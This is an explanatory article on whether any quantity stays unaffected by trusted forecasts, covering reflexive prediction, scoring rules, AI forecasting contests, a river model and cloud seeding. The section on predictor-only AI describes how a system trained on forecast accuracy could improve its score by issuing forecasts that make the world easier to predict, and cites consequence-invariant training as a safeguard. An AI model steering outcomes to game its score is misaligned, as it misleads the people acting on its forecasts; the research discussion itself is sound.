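# Whether any quantity stays isolated from a powerful and trusted predictor

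## What it means for a quantity to be isolated from a forecast

A forecast is an estimate of a quantity, or of the chance of an event, made before anyone can check it. People who believe a forecast often act on it, and their actions can change the outcome. Economists, sociologists and philosophers have written about this effect for roughly a century, mostly in relation to prices, elections and banks. Machine-learning researchers took it up in 2020 under the name "performative prediction".

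A newspaper's front page might give a 90 per cent chance that a certain bank will fail this week and a 90 per cent chance of rain tomorrow. Depositors who read about the bank may rush to withdraw their money, and a bank that would otherwise have survived the week can run out of cash as a result. People who read the weather forecast take umbrellas, which affects who gets wet but not whether it rains.

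The sociologist Robert Merton argued in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) that the power of a prediction to make itself true is "peculiar to human affairs". In his parable, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction changes. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had already contrasted natural with social events in 1928, and had concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction* (2023). Many later writers have kept this distinction. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of the machine-learning work, predictions are performative whenever they concern people.

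The web article *Self-fulfilling prophecy* quotes a slightly longer version of Merton's passage, which limits the exemption to nature "untouched by human hands". The added words make the comet exempt because nobody can reach it, regardless of whether it belongs to nature or society. A river is also natural, but if there is a dam upstream, a forecast of flooding may lead the operators to hold water back. How much stays isolated once forecasts are excellent, people trust them, and those people can act on nearly everything? Answering that requires a more exact definition of what it means for a forecast to leave a quantity unaffected.

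### Targets and reaction functions

The target is the quantity or event that a forecast is about, such as whether a bank fails or how many millimetres of rain fall on a town. The reaction function gives the expected outcome for each forecast that someone might issue. Suppose a navigation app predicts how many cars will use a side road in the next hour. If it predicts 200, drivers expect a quiet road and 600 use it, but if it predicts 600, many stay away and only 200 use it. If the number of cars falls steadily between those two forecasts, the reaction function over that range is 800 minus the forecast.

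If the published forecast is 400 cars, 400 arrive. This forecast is self-consistent, meaning that it is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. Mathematicians would call it a fixed point of the reaction function. The forecast of 200 is self-defeating, because publishing it drives the outcome away from 200.

For yes-or-no events the forecast is a probability, and the reaction function turns an announced probability into an actual one. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, work with a newspaper whose AI publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use it in deciding whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

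f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The table shows some values of this function alongside those for a rain forecast on a day with a 30 per cent chance of rain.

| Published forecast | Chance of a bank run afterwards | Chance of rain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 30% | 24.6% | 30% |
| 60% | 60% | 30% |
| 80% | 82.1% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 100% | 94.6% | 30% |

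The rain column is flat, so only one forecast is correct. The bank column has three self-consistent forecasts, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, and a newspaper that printed any of them would be right. If the paper started at 30 per cent and revised each new forecast to match the chance the last one had produced, its forecasts would fall towards 10, or rise towards 90 if it had started at 80. The chance of a bank run therefore has no single value until the paper picks a number to print.

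A forecasting problem can also have no correct answer. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials order social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large outbreak is above one half. Distancing always prevents the outbreak, and without it the outbreak always comes. A forecast above one half therefore makes the probability zero, and any other forecast makes it one, so every forecast is wrong. This is possible because the reaction function jumps at one half. Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, showed in 1954 that a reaction function without jumps always has a self-consistent forecast.

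### The definition

A quantity can be isolated from a forecast and still be correlated with it, as it must be if the forecast is useful. When a good forecaster announces a 90 per cent chance of rain, it rains far more often than when she announces 10 per cent, even though her announcement does not affect the weather. In symbols, P(rain | forecast of 90%) is much larger than P(rain | forecast of 10%), where the vertical bar means "given that we observe".

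The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X) to distinguish setting X by an intervention from observing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) defines an intervention as setting a variable by a process that overrides its usual causes and leaves the causes of all other variables unchanged. The same encyclopedia's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the difference between observing and intervening with a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so reading the needle helps predict the storm. If an experimenter uses a randomising device to set the needle, its position no longer depends on the air pressure and is no longer correlated with the storm.

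For a forecast, picture someone at the printing press who replaces the forecaster's number with one drawn from a hat. P(Y | do(F)) is the probability distribution of the target Y when forecast F goes out by that route. A target is isolated if this distribution is the same for every forecast:

P(Y | do(F)) = P(Y | do(F′)) for all forecasts F and F′.

An isolated target has a flat reaction function, meaning that its distribution is the same whatever the forecast. If any two forecasts would lead to different distributions, the target is reflexive, or "performative" in machine learning. Boeken and colleagues use "forecast-invariant" for a slightly more general property, which also covers forecasts that depend on another variable, such as a policy. Isolation is the case with no such variable.

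The intervention changes only the published forecast. Everything else stays the same, including the public's trust in the forecaster. Newspaper readers therefore must not know about the hat. If they did, they would ignore the number, and even the bank would appear isolated.

Whether a quantity is isolated also depends on who receives the forecast and what they can do. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which may. If an economist forecasts the bank's failure but tells no one, the forecast does not cause any withdrawals. Similarly, a river's level may be isolated from every forecast before a dam is built and reflexive afterwards, even though neither the river's physics nor the forecasts have changed. The question of whether a target is isolated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the audience and its powers.

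### The assumption behind forecast scoring

The usual methods of grading forecasters assume isolation. They come partly from a problem that the computer scientist John McCarthy (1981) described in a letter about his 1956 paper. The problem was how to pay a weatherman so that he reports the probabilities he believes, when the payment may depend only on the probabilities he reports and the weather that follows.

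A payment rule that makes honesty the best policy is a proper scoring rule. The most familiar one fines the forecaster the square of his error. Say the weatherman believes that the chance of rain is 0.3 and reports r. If it rains the fine is (1 − r)², and if it stays dry the fine is r², so he expects to pay

0.3 (1 − r)² + 0.7 r².

The expected penalty is smallest at r = 0.3, where it is 0.21. Reporting 0.2 or 0.4 instead raises it to 0.22. The weatherman therefore does best by reporting the probability he believes, and the employer doesn't need a way to check what he believes.

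The argument works because the 0.3 stays fixed while r varies. McCarthy made this a condition of his 1956 paper. Boeken and colleagues, who use "principal" for whoever pays for the forecast, quote the condition as "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event". They add that most later work on scoring rules assumes the same, usually without saying so. The condition is easy to accept for a weatherman and his employer. If the weatherman makes forecasts about the bank instead, the 0.3 in the formula becomes f(r), a number that depends on his report. The proof that honesty minimises the fine then no longer applies, and "honesty" has to mean reporting a number that will be true once he has reported it.

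### Isolation as a matter of degree

The definition requires exact equality, which few things outside mathematics satisfy, so it is useful to be able to describe targets as nearly isolated. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, by the philosopher Matthew Kopec (2011), introduced helpful terms while correcting an older debate, in which philosophers had counted a prediction as reflexive only if announcing it was enough to determine whether it came true. Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if announcing it is enough to switch it from true to false or from false to true, and weakly reflexive if announcing it is enough to change the probability of the predicted event. Every strongly reflexive prediction is also weakly reflexive, and weak reflexivity comes in degrees.

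His example is a presidential election between Smith and Jones. Smith leads by nine votes among those who have decided, and ten undecided voters will each flip a coin. An analyst wrongly concludes that Jones will win. If she keeps this to herself, Jones wins only if all ten coin flips favor Jones, so Smith's chance of winning is 1,023 in 1,024. If she announces it on television, 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. Jones then leads by nine, and Jones's chance of winning becomes 1,023 in 1,024.

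The broadcast changes the winner of the presidential election in 1,022 of the 1,024 possible results, yet the prediction is not strongly reflexive. The two exceptions are when all ten coins favour Jones, who then wins with or without the broadcast, and when all ten favour Smith, who then wins by one vote despite it. A definition that excludes this case because of those two results is too strict, as Kopec argues, since almost anything of interest to a social scientist involves some chance.

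Kopec compares announcing a prediction with keeping silent, whereas isolation depends on comparing one forecast with another. The two comparisons usually agree, but they can differ when the mere act of publishing a forecast has an effect. For example, some depositors might be frightened to see their bank in a forecasting column, whatever number appeared beside it. On Kopec's definition, such a prediction is reflexive. But if the number made no difference, the bank's failure would count as isolated, because the forecaster could not make it more or less likely by choosing which number to publish.

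*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) gives a simple measure of how much a forecast affects its target. If the probability of an event would have been p, and the forecaster announces q, the probability becomes αq + (1 − α)p, where α lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the original probability is 20 per cent and the forecast is 60 per cent. If α is 0, the probability stays at 20 per cent and the target is isolated. If α is 0.5, it rises to 40 per cent, and if α is 1, it rises to 60 per cent, matching the forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a more general measure, sensitivity, which limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the predictive model. When sensitivity is zero, the data don't depend on the model, as ordinary statistics assumes. For a single published probability, the natural counterpart is the steepest slope of the reaction function, which is zero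 for the rain in the table, α in the simple model, and about 1.25 for the bank.

How small a slope must be to count as close enough to flat depends on the stakes. A slope of 0.01 hardly matters for one forecast of one event, but it may matter a good deal when a system issues millions of forecasts and gains from a small influence on each outcome.

### Predictability, physical contact and harm

An isolated target need not be predictable. The draw of a fair lottery is isolated from any published forecast of it, but nobody can predict it better than the bare odds allow. Successful prediction also doesn't show that a target is isolated. Among many banks for which the newspaper prints a 90 per cent chance of a run, about nine in ten will have one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows more generally that even where predictions influence outcomes, it is always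 possible to make predictions that match the frequencies that follow, though some of these are poor predictions that explain none of the variation between cases. In the simple model with α, a forecast of 20 per cent is correct for an event whose original chance is 20 per cent, whatever the value of α. A forecaster who always announced the original chance would therefore build up the same record with an isolated target as with a highly reflexive one, and the difference would appear only if she announced something else.

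A forecasting computer's physical effect on a quantity matters to isolation only if the effect depends on the content of the forecast, in a way that someone could foresee or exploit. A computer that forecasts the weather also warms the air around it, and because the atmosphere amplifies small disturbances, the storms of some later month might well have fallen on different days had the machine stayed off. But the machine gives off much the same heat whether it prints 10 per cent or 90 per cent, so nearly all of the warming cancels out when one forecast is compared with another. Drug trials rely on the same kind of comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a drug that does nothing, given to patients who recover faster anyway because of the placebo effect. Comparing them with patients who got no pill would make the drug look effective, so the right comparison is with patients who got a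 dummy pill.

Printing one number rather than another must slightly change the predictor's waste heat, and in a chaotic atmosphere that small difference may eventually decide whether it rains. But nobody can work out which number would bring the rain, so on any evidence that anyone could have, the probability of rain is the same after either forecast. Rain therefore still counts as isolated, because the definition is about probabilities. This would change if a predictor could trace the effects of its own heat through the atmosphere and choose its numbers accordingly, since it could then use the heat to influence the rain.

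Influence through content, by contrast, needs no contact between the machine and the target. The newspaper's computer could be sealed in a vault on another continent and still cause the bank to fail, as long as someone carried the forecast out and others believed it. The target doesn't need to hear the forecast either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a lender whose model predicts that a customer will default. The lender therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely whether or not the customer learns of the prediction.

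Isolation also does not make a question harmless. The height of tomorrow's tide on a particular beach is about as well isolated as anything on Earth, but a forecast of it could help a smuggler or an invading army plan a landing. The safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) accordingly does not cover deliberate misuse of an honest predictor. Reflexive targets, meanwhile, can be good ones to ask about. In another example from Kehrenberg and colleagues, some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them do so, which would make the forecasts wrong.

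### Why the question matters for AI that only predicts

Some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building systems, once called oracles, that answer questions about the world and pursue no goals in it. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that proper scoring rules are an obvious way to train such a system. If its targets are isolated, it can score well only by being accurate. If they are reflexive, it can also improve its score by issuing forecasts that make the world easier to predict, and training that rewards low error could favour a system that does this. Bengio and colleagues, who propose a predictor of this kind, acknowledge the worry and do not rely on isolated targets to address it. They require consequence-invariant training, in which the effects of the system's released predictions never reward, penalise or select it. They also treat each released prediction as an intervention,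 in the sense of do(F), whose consequences the system may forecast like any others. The need for such precautions depends on how many of the questions people want to ask have isolated targets, and on whether those targets would stay isolated once the system was powerful and trusted.

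## The argument that power and trust leave few quantities isolated

A short argument suggests that most of the questions people would put to such a system do not have isolated targets. For a single forecast it has four premises:

1. The forecast reaches people who believe it.
2. Some of them care how the target turns out.
3. Some of those who care can alter the target before it is too late.
4. What they do to the target depends on what the forecast says.

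It follows that the target is reflexive. One more premise makes the argument general:

5. As technology grows, people can alter more and more targets in time.

If that is right, Merton's comet is exempt only for as long as nobody can push it.

Harel's *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (2026) opens with a standard case that the philosopher Roger Buck described in 1963. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Growers read the forecast, believe it and switch so much land to other crops that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. The case meets all four premises of the argument: the growers believe the economist, their income depends on the price, they control how much wheat is grown, and they would have planted more if he had forecast a shortage.

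Power and trust do not quite guarantee that few quantities stay isolated, because people's reactions to a prediction can cancel out. If a forecast of a close election brings out as many extra voters for one candidate as for the other, each candidate's chance of winning may hardly change. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, though, so this exception matters only where opposing reactions are roughly equal.

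A target can also be reflexive when nobody believes the forecast. Harel imagines a ministry whose chief economist controls the price of wheat and predicts how much farmers will grow at that price. The growers think the price is too low, so they deliberately grow less than he predicted. They accept a loss this year, hoping the shortage will discredit him and persuade the minister to raise the price. No number he publishes can be right, since they choose how much to grow after seeing it. Grunberg and Modigliani had compared this situation to a game of matching coins in which one player must show his coin first, and they thought it unimportant in practice. Harel suspects that deliberate underproduction explains some of the shortages that follow price controls, but concedes this would be hard to verify because firms would hide what they were doing.

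### Adapting and altering

People value rain forecasts because they help them decide when to carry an umbrella, hang out washing or harvest crops. Someone who takes an umbrella is adapting, or changing her own exposure to the target. Someone who seeds the cloud is altering, or changing the target itself. The decision to take an umbrella depends on the forecast but does not affect the rain, so people can believe a forecast and save a great deal of money by using it while its target stays isolated. Premise 4 is only about altering. Reading it as the looser claim that people act on forecasts makes the argument seem to cover far more than it does.

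With social targets, adapting to a prediction tends to alter the outcome too. Buck's growers each switched crops to protect their own income, not to change the price of wheat, but the price depends on how much wheat they all plant, so their separate decisions changed it together. Depositors who withdraw their savings to protect them and drivers who avoid a busy road also alter the outcome they are responding to. This takes no special powers, which is probably why economists and sociologists ran into the problem long before meteorologists did. Rain, rivers or comets become reflexive only if somebody acts on them directly, and that usually takes technology.

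Medicine lies somewhere in between. *When Predictions Shape Reality* uses two hospital examples. Some models estimate the chance that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted. A high estimate prompts extra follow-up care, a deliberate attempt to change the outcome, which can keep the patient at home and make the forecast wrong. Other models estimate the chance that a patient will die. Doctors may adapt to a high estimate by replacing life-saving treatment with supportive care because they think the patient will die anyway, and this change can itself cause the death.

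### The dispute over missiles and wheat growers

Between 1956 and 1976 a handful of philosophers argued about whether reflexive predictions occur outside human affairs. Merton had written that self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions are "not found among predictions about the world of nature", a claim that Adolf Grünbaum quotes in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"* (1963). Grünbaum had first disputed the claim in 1956, with the example of a guided missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss if it stays on its present course, and sends this information to the missile as new instructions. The missile then changes course and hits. Every step obeys ordinary physics, and Grünbaum asked how the case differed in principle from that of the economist and the wheat growers.

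Buck answered that growers act on beliefs, whereas a missile obeys orders. Harel lists Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. Its truth must depend on whether it became public. The publicity must have been necessary for the "social actors involved" to hold the beliefs they acted on. They must have believed the prediction and acted on it, or have been ready to if it had been made public. Finally, something about the publicity or its consequences must have been abnormal or unexpected. Grünbaum replied that his missile example was an objection to Merton, not to Buck's definition, and Buck concluded that they had been "engaged in a polite exercise of talking past each other". In 1976 Vetterling pointed out that a definition that mentions social actors restricts the effect to people before the argument begins.

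Romanos's 1973 paper defines reflexive predictions without requiring that anyone react to them. It counts a prediction as reflexive if the way someone words and disseminates it is a causal factor in its coming out true or false. Harel objects that this definition is too broad. Suppose a scholar forecasts how many articles certain journals will publish, and publishes the forecast in one of them. If the total would otherwise have fallen one short, his own article makes the forecast true, even though nobody reacted to it.

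The definition of isolation classifies both examples. The scholar's target is isolated, because his article adds one to the total whatever number he prints in it. The missile's is reflexive, because the missile would have kept flying straight if the computer had calculated that it was on course. Isolation depends on whether a different output would have led to a different outcome, so it doesn't matter that the computer's prediction, which concerned only the missile's "present course", was strictly speaking never false.

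Truth is a poor test in other cases as well. *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) discusses experiments that Marwell and Ames published in 1981. Participants could contribute resources to something that would benefit everyone, or keep them and let others contribute. A strong version of economic theory predicted that nobody would contribute anything. People usually gave between 40 and 60 per cent of their resources, but graduate students of economics gave only about 20 per cent. Researchers still disagree about whether studying economics makes people more selfish or selfish people are more likely to choose economics.

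If the teaching is responsible, the theory moved behaviour a long way towards its prediction, though the prediction never came true. Lowe objects that Romanos's definition misses such a case. Kopec's probabilistic version counts it as extremely weak reflexivity, because the chance that everyone gives exactly nothing remains tiny. But if the target is the amount people give, its distribution has shifted a good deal, which makes it reflexive under the definition of isolation.

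Harel also gives examples from the natural sciences. Some decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups responded, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took the species off its list of endangered animals. Harel credits the conservation work for this. In an invented case, a physicist announces that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days, and he is right that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer then invents one that can, which he would almost certainly never have done without the forecast. People may therefore be able to change more than the technology available at the time of a forecast would allow.

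Harel concludes that reactions require agents, meaning beings that act on their beliefs to reach their goals. In Harel's view, humans are the only agents known so far, though animals, robots or advanced AI systems could in principle qualify. But isolation can fail even without an agent. A program that trades shares according to a forecast will move the price whether or not it has beliefs, just as the missile turned without any. Premise 1 should therefore cover any recipient that acts as if the forecast were true, and people are connecting more and more machines of this kind to forecasts.

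### How far people trust forecasters

Forecasters gain or lose trust partly through the effects of their own forecasts. The sociologist Richard Henshel described a "prestige loop", which Aligica presents as the key concept in Henshel's work on prediction in *Social Predictions, Institutional Design and Prestige Loops* (2009). Accurate predictions earn a forecaster prestige, which leads more people to act on the next prediction. If their actions help bring about the predicted outcome, the prediction will be more accurate than the forecaster's insight alone would have made it, and the forecaster's prestige grows again.

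In the simple model with α, a forecaster's following can improve her record without improving her judgement. If she wrongly announces 60 per cent for an event with a 20 per cent chance, she is off by 40 percentage points when nobody listens, but by only 20 when α is 0.5.

Self-defeating forecasts have the opposite effect. The more the growers trust the economist, the more land they switch, and the less accurate his forecast of a glut becomes. Some of them will ignore him the next year, which will make his forecast more accurate. Trust in such a forecaster tends to limit itself, unless he learns to allow for the reaction. Forecasters can also build a reputation on isolated targets and carry it over to reflexive ones. For example, people who trust an astronomer because he predicts eclipses correctly might start asking him about banks.

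AI forecasters have recently begun to earn a reputation. The website Metaculus, which runs forecasting contests, compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In the second quarter of 2025 the professionals led by about 20 points per question. By summer 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found far too small to distinguish from chance, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had put AI systems level with superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On September 5 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best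 human forecasters*.

Customers have begun to act on these systems' forecasts. Hedge funds are the quickest to buy them, according to one founder in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, The Straits Times, October 2026). Mantic, a British start-up, supplies a large American company with likely scenarios for how its industry will be regulated, and has worked for the British government. Its co-founder Toby Shevlane thinks AI forecasting is "probably already having a small impact" on financial markets, because some of Mantic's customers use it when they trade.

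Low prices may do as much as accuracy to spread such forecasts. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked an AI forecaster for the probability that the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The forecast was 7 per cent, took five minutes and cost $8. A team of human superforecasters might have spent weeks on the question and charged tens of thousands of dollars. Alexander also expects people to accept a figure like 11 per cent more readily from a machine, because science fiction has accustomed them to machines that give such figures.

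Even so, people trust AI forecasters less than their scores justify. Alexander got forecasts of 1 per cent and 2.2 per cent from two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI. His own movement had recently put a lot of money and effort into this cause. He was briefly alarmed, but decided that the question was probably outside what these systems do well, and kept his hopes. He cared about the outcome and belonged to a group that was trying to change it, but he didn't believe the forecasts. He may have been right not to. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) notes that the best forecasters, human and artificial, have underestimated AI progress every year. It also says that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously.

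The bots earn their contest scores while hardly anyone acts on their answers. When an AI in a contest estimates who will win an election in Nepal, few Nepali voters will hear of the estimate. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the same system would be if ministers and investors acted on its forecasts.

### A river that people can lower

Trust and power multiply each other, and a simple model of a river makes this easy to see. The river will crest at m = 10 metres if nobody intervenes, and the people who live along it want a crest of g = 6 metres. Some of them can divert or hold back water. If the published forecast is f, then

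expected crest = m − k(f − g).

The difference f − g is the excess that readers of the forecast expect. The number k is the share of people who believe the forecast times the share of the excess that people could remove if everyone believed it. If the forecast is 6 metres or less, no one acts and the river crests at 10 metres. The table compares a river that people can barely influence with one that they largely control.

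| Published forecast | Crest if k = 0.02 | Crest if k = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 10.00 m | 10.00 m |
| 7 m | 9.98 m | 9.10 m |
| 8 m | 9.96 m | 8.20 m |
| 9 m | 9.94 m | 7.30 m |
| 10 m | 9.92 m | 6.40 m |

When k is 0.02, the whole range of forecasts changes the river's level by eight centimetres, so the level is isolated for most purposes. A forecaster who ignores the reaction and announces 10 metres when k is 0.9 will be wrong by 3.6 metres.

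To find the self-consistent forecast, set the crest equal to the forecast, so that f = m − k(f − g). Collecting the terms in f gives

f = (m + kg) / (1 + k).

This is 9.92 metres for k = 0.02 and 8.11 metres for k = 0.9.

Suppose a fifth of the people believe the forecaster, and the whole population acting together could remove a tenth of the excess, so k is 0.02. If belief rises to nine-tenths while the river works stay as they are, k is only 0.09 and the self-consistent forecast is 9.67 metres. If instead engineers build works that could remove the whole excess, but belief stays at a fifth, k is 0.2 and the forecast is 9.33 metres. With both changes, k reaches 0.9. The target is isolated if nobody can alter the river, however trusted the forecaster is, or if everyone ignores the forecaster, however many dams the river has. A target can therefore seem safely isolated for a long time and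 then become reflexive rather quickly once trust and power have both grown.

A forecaster who tried to reach 8.11 metres by trial and error would close in on it slowly, from alternate sides. If she announced 10, the river would crest at 6.4. If she then announced 6.4 for the next identical flood, it would crest at 9.64, and announcing 9.64 would lead to a crest of 6.72. Buck thought that correct public prediction depended on such a sequence converging. Grunberg and Modigliani's *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) calls this a tempting mistake and a misreading of their theorem. The self-consistent forecast exists whether or not successive corrections lead to it, and a forecaster who knows the reaction function can solve for it before she publishes anything.

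But she must know k, which depends on what people think of her and what they can build. The engineer with the asteroid is an extreme example of a reaction that no forecaster could have included in the formula.

In this model, a false forecast can also do more good than the accurate one. The river crests at 8.11 metres after a forecast of 8.11, more than two metres higher than people want, but at 6.4 metres after a false forecast of 10. People do less when the forecast is lower, so a forecaster who lowers her forecast to allow for their efforts also weakens those efforts. She could avoid this by publishing a conditional forecast of the crest to expect if nobody acts.

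### From what people could alter to what they will alter

An old remark about computers is a bold statement of the idea that technology will bring more and more targets within reach: "All stable processes we shall predict. All unstable processes we shall control." MacTutor, a website on the history of mathematics, lists it as a saying of the mathematician John von Neumann, but Today in Science History's *Unstable Quotes* traces the words to the physicist Freeman Dyson, on page 182 of his book *Infinite in All Directions*. Dyson was recalling a talk that von Neumann had given at Princeton around 1950, and describing what von Neumann hoped to do about the weather once computers were large enough. In an unstable system, a small push at the right moment can grow into a large effect, so anyone who can calculate the push can steer the system with little force.

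Von Neumann's published views were nearly as ambitious. In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), he proposed spreading microscopic layers of coloured matter on ice fields, or in the air above them, to melt the ice and change the local climate. He thought this would take about as much investment as building the railways had, and that people might also be able to correct hurricanes or at least weaken them. The main difficulty was predicting the effects in detail, which he believed science would soon be able to do.

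If that was the main difficulty, better prediction is a source of power. A system that could forecast the atmosphere well enough to win everyone's trust could also work out which interventions would change it, so the two factors in k would tend to rise together. This supports the general argument more strongly than the growth of machinery does.

Von Neumann also thought that the sun's energy output would stay out of reach. Changing it is "beyond human power", he wrote, but people might change the fraction that the Earth keeps. He added that "what could be done, of course, is no index to what should be done". What could be done also doesn't show what people will do, which the general argument depends on. Premise 5 supports the claim that someone could alter almost any target. The conclusion that few targets are isolated requires the much stronger claim that, for most targets, people would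 act differently after different forecasts.

The stronger claim is false if it covers all quantities. Nobody cares how many pebbles a given wave will turn over, so nobody would interfere with them if the forecast were high. Defenders can fairly reply that people mostly ask for forecasts of things that matter to them. But people who care about a quantity often have reason to adapt to it rather than change it. A village whose houses stand on stilts has little need to lower its river, and technology makes adapting easier as well as altering. People may also disagree about what they want. Von Neumann saw that it was far from obvious which regions would gain or lose if someone warmed or cooled the Earth, and measures in the Arctic might control the weather of countries far to the south. Those who stood to lose would have reason to prevent such measures, however cheap they became.

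Complete control can make a target isolated again. If the keepers of a dam have good gauges of their own and always hold the river at 6 metres, the crest will be 6 metres whatever the forecast, so the reaction function is flat. Power makes a target reflexive only if the people who hold that power are guided by the forecast. They are more likely to be guided by it when it is much better than anything they could work out themselves, as an excellent predictor's forecast often would be.

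Recent writers differ widely on how common isolated targets are. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) refers in passing to "the unlikely case where the question is not performative after all". The underlying idea is that people consult an oracle because they want its answer to influence them. That is equally true of someone who asks whether to take an umbrella, but her question has an isolated target. Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed. Her investors will read the answer too, and it will affect how much money they put in and how hard everyone works, so anything that influences the readers also influences the target.

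*When Predictions Shape Reality* ties the effect to predictions about people instead, and describes feedback loops as common in product recommendations and medical diagnosis but less prevalent in weather prediction. This is a reasonable summary of what machine-learning models do at present, but it is less reliable as a general rule. A forecast of how many of a country's pensioners will turn out to have blood group O is about people, but announcing it will not change their blood groups. Conversely, the survey itself mentions that climate forecasts can inform policies that affect the environment.

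Subject matter is a good guide to isolation only while people have little power over anything except one another. As their power grows, it becomes more useful to ask whether anyone would rather change the predicted quantity than adapt to it, and whether they would rely on that particular forecast when deciding what to do. Heitzig's "unlikely" seems about right for a start-up's prospects, or for the level of a river whose dam keepers have no better source of information. It does not seem right for the sun's output, and it may or may not be right for the weather.

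## Weather and climate as test cases

People have been trying to increase rainfall since the 1940s, even though rain is the textbook example of an isolated target. Cloud seeding is now routine in parts of the American West, researchers are working out how small interventions might steer a hurricane, and a few groups want to cool the planet by dimming sunlight. These efforts make the weather reflexive only if they change it appreciably and a different forecast would have led people to act differently.

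### How silver iodide makes snow

Droplets in a cloud can stay liquid well below 0 °C, as what meteorologists call supercooled water, if they contain no particle for ice to form on. The droplets are too small to fall, so a cloud may carry its water past a dry mountain range. Silver iodide can bring some of it down because its crystal lattice resembles that of ice. In Boise State Public Radio's *The GAO says better data should be kept about weather modification efforts* (2026), a technician explains that the water molecules readily form ice when a droplet touches the crystal. The ice crystals then grow until they are heavy enough to fall as snow.

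His team sprays a silver iodide solution into a propane flame on the ground. Other crews burn flares on aircraft, and the Californian company Rainmaker uses drones. The method works only in clouds colder than about −5 °C, according to Infobae's *Drones que hacen llover* (2026), and it cannot create clouds.

The best physical evidence comes from SNOWIE, an experiment in the Payette basin of Idaho in January 2017. An aircraft flew back and forth across the wind along tracks of about 50 kilometres, releasing silver iodide. *Quantifying snowfall from orographic cloud seeding* (Friedrich, Ikeda and colleagues, 2020) analysed three days with little or no natural snow. Radar showed lines of snow drifting downwind from the tracks, so the researchers could separate the seeded snow from the rest. They used snow gauges to convert the radar echoes into amounts of water. The last column of the table gives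 the amount of water divided by the area on which it fell.

| Day in January 2017 | Minutes of seeding | Water produced | Area | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19th | 20 | 123,000 m³ | 2,327 km² | 0.05 mm |
| 20th | 86 | 241,000 m³ | 1,838 km² | 0.13 mm |
| 31st | 24 | 340,000 m³ | 2,410 km² | 0.14 mm |

Individual gauges recorded between 0.05 and 0.28 millimetres as the lines passed over them. The smallest reading was within the instrument's error of 0.1 millimetres. On the 31st, one of two gauges at the same site registered 0.25 millimetres from the seeded cloud, while the other showed no noticeable change in the rate of snowfall. The radar totals are also uncertain, typically by a fifth to a half.

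SNOWIE showed that cloud seeding can produce snow, but not how much a programme adds over a winter, because the researchers analysed only three days and chose ones when natural snow would not hide the result. On an ordinary stormy day, nobody knows how much snow the cloud would have dropped without seeding.

In *Cloud Seeding Technology* (2024), the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates programmes for Congress, reviewed the wider evidence. Estimates of the extra precipitation from cloud seeding ranged from nothing to 20 per cent. In one study with 118 randomised cases, the average gain was 3 per cent, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Another study found the same average gain over nine cases between 1977 and 2018, but seven of the nine were inconclusive.

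Newer work has added measurements like SNOWIE's. In April 2026 Rainmaker (2026) announced that it had found 82 radar signatures of seeding over Oregon and Utah, representing 143 million gallons of water (about 540,000 cubic metres). That is less than seeding produced in SNOWIE's three days, though the company thinks it is a small fraction of what its flights yielded that season. Katja Friedrich, who led the SNOWIE analysis, told Infobae that the company must put its results through peer review if it wants to be credible.

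In the winter of 2025–26, university researchers began Utah's largest field study of cloud seeding. Fox 13's *New cloud seeding study over northern Wasatch Range* quotes a state meteorologist's estimate that seeding adds 6 to 12 per cent, but the scientists expect to need at least two years of analysis before reaching final conclusions.

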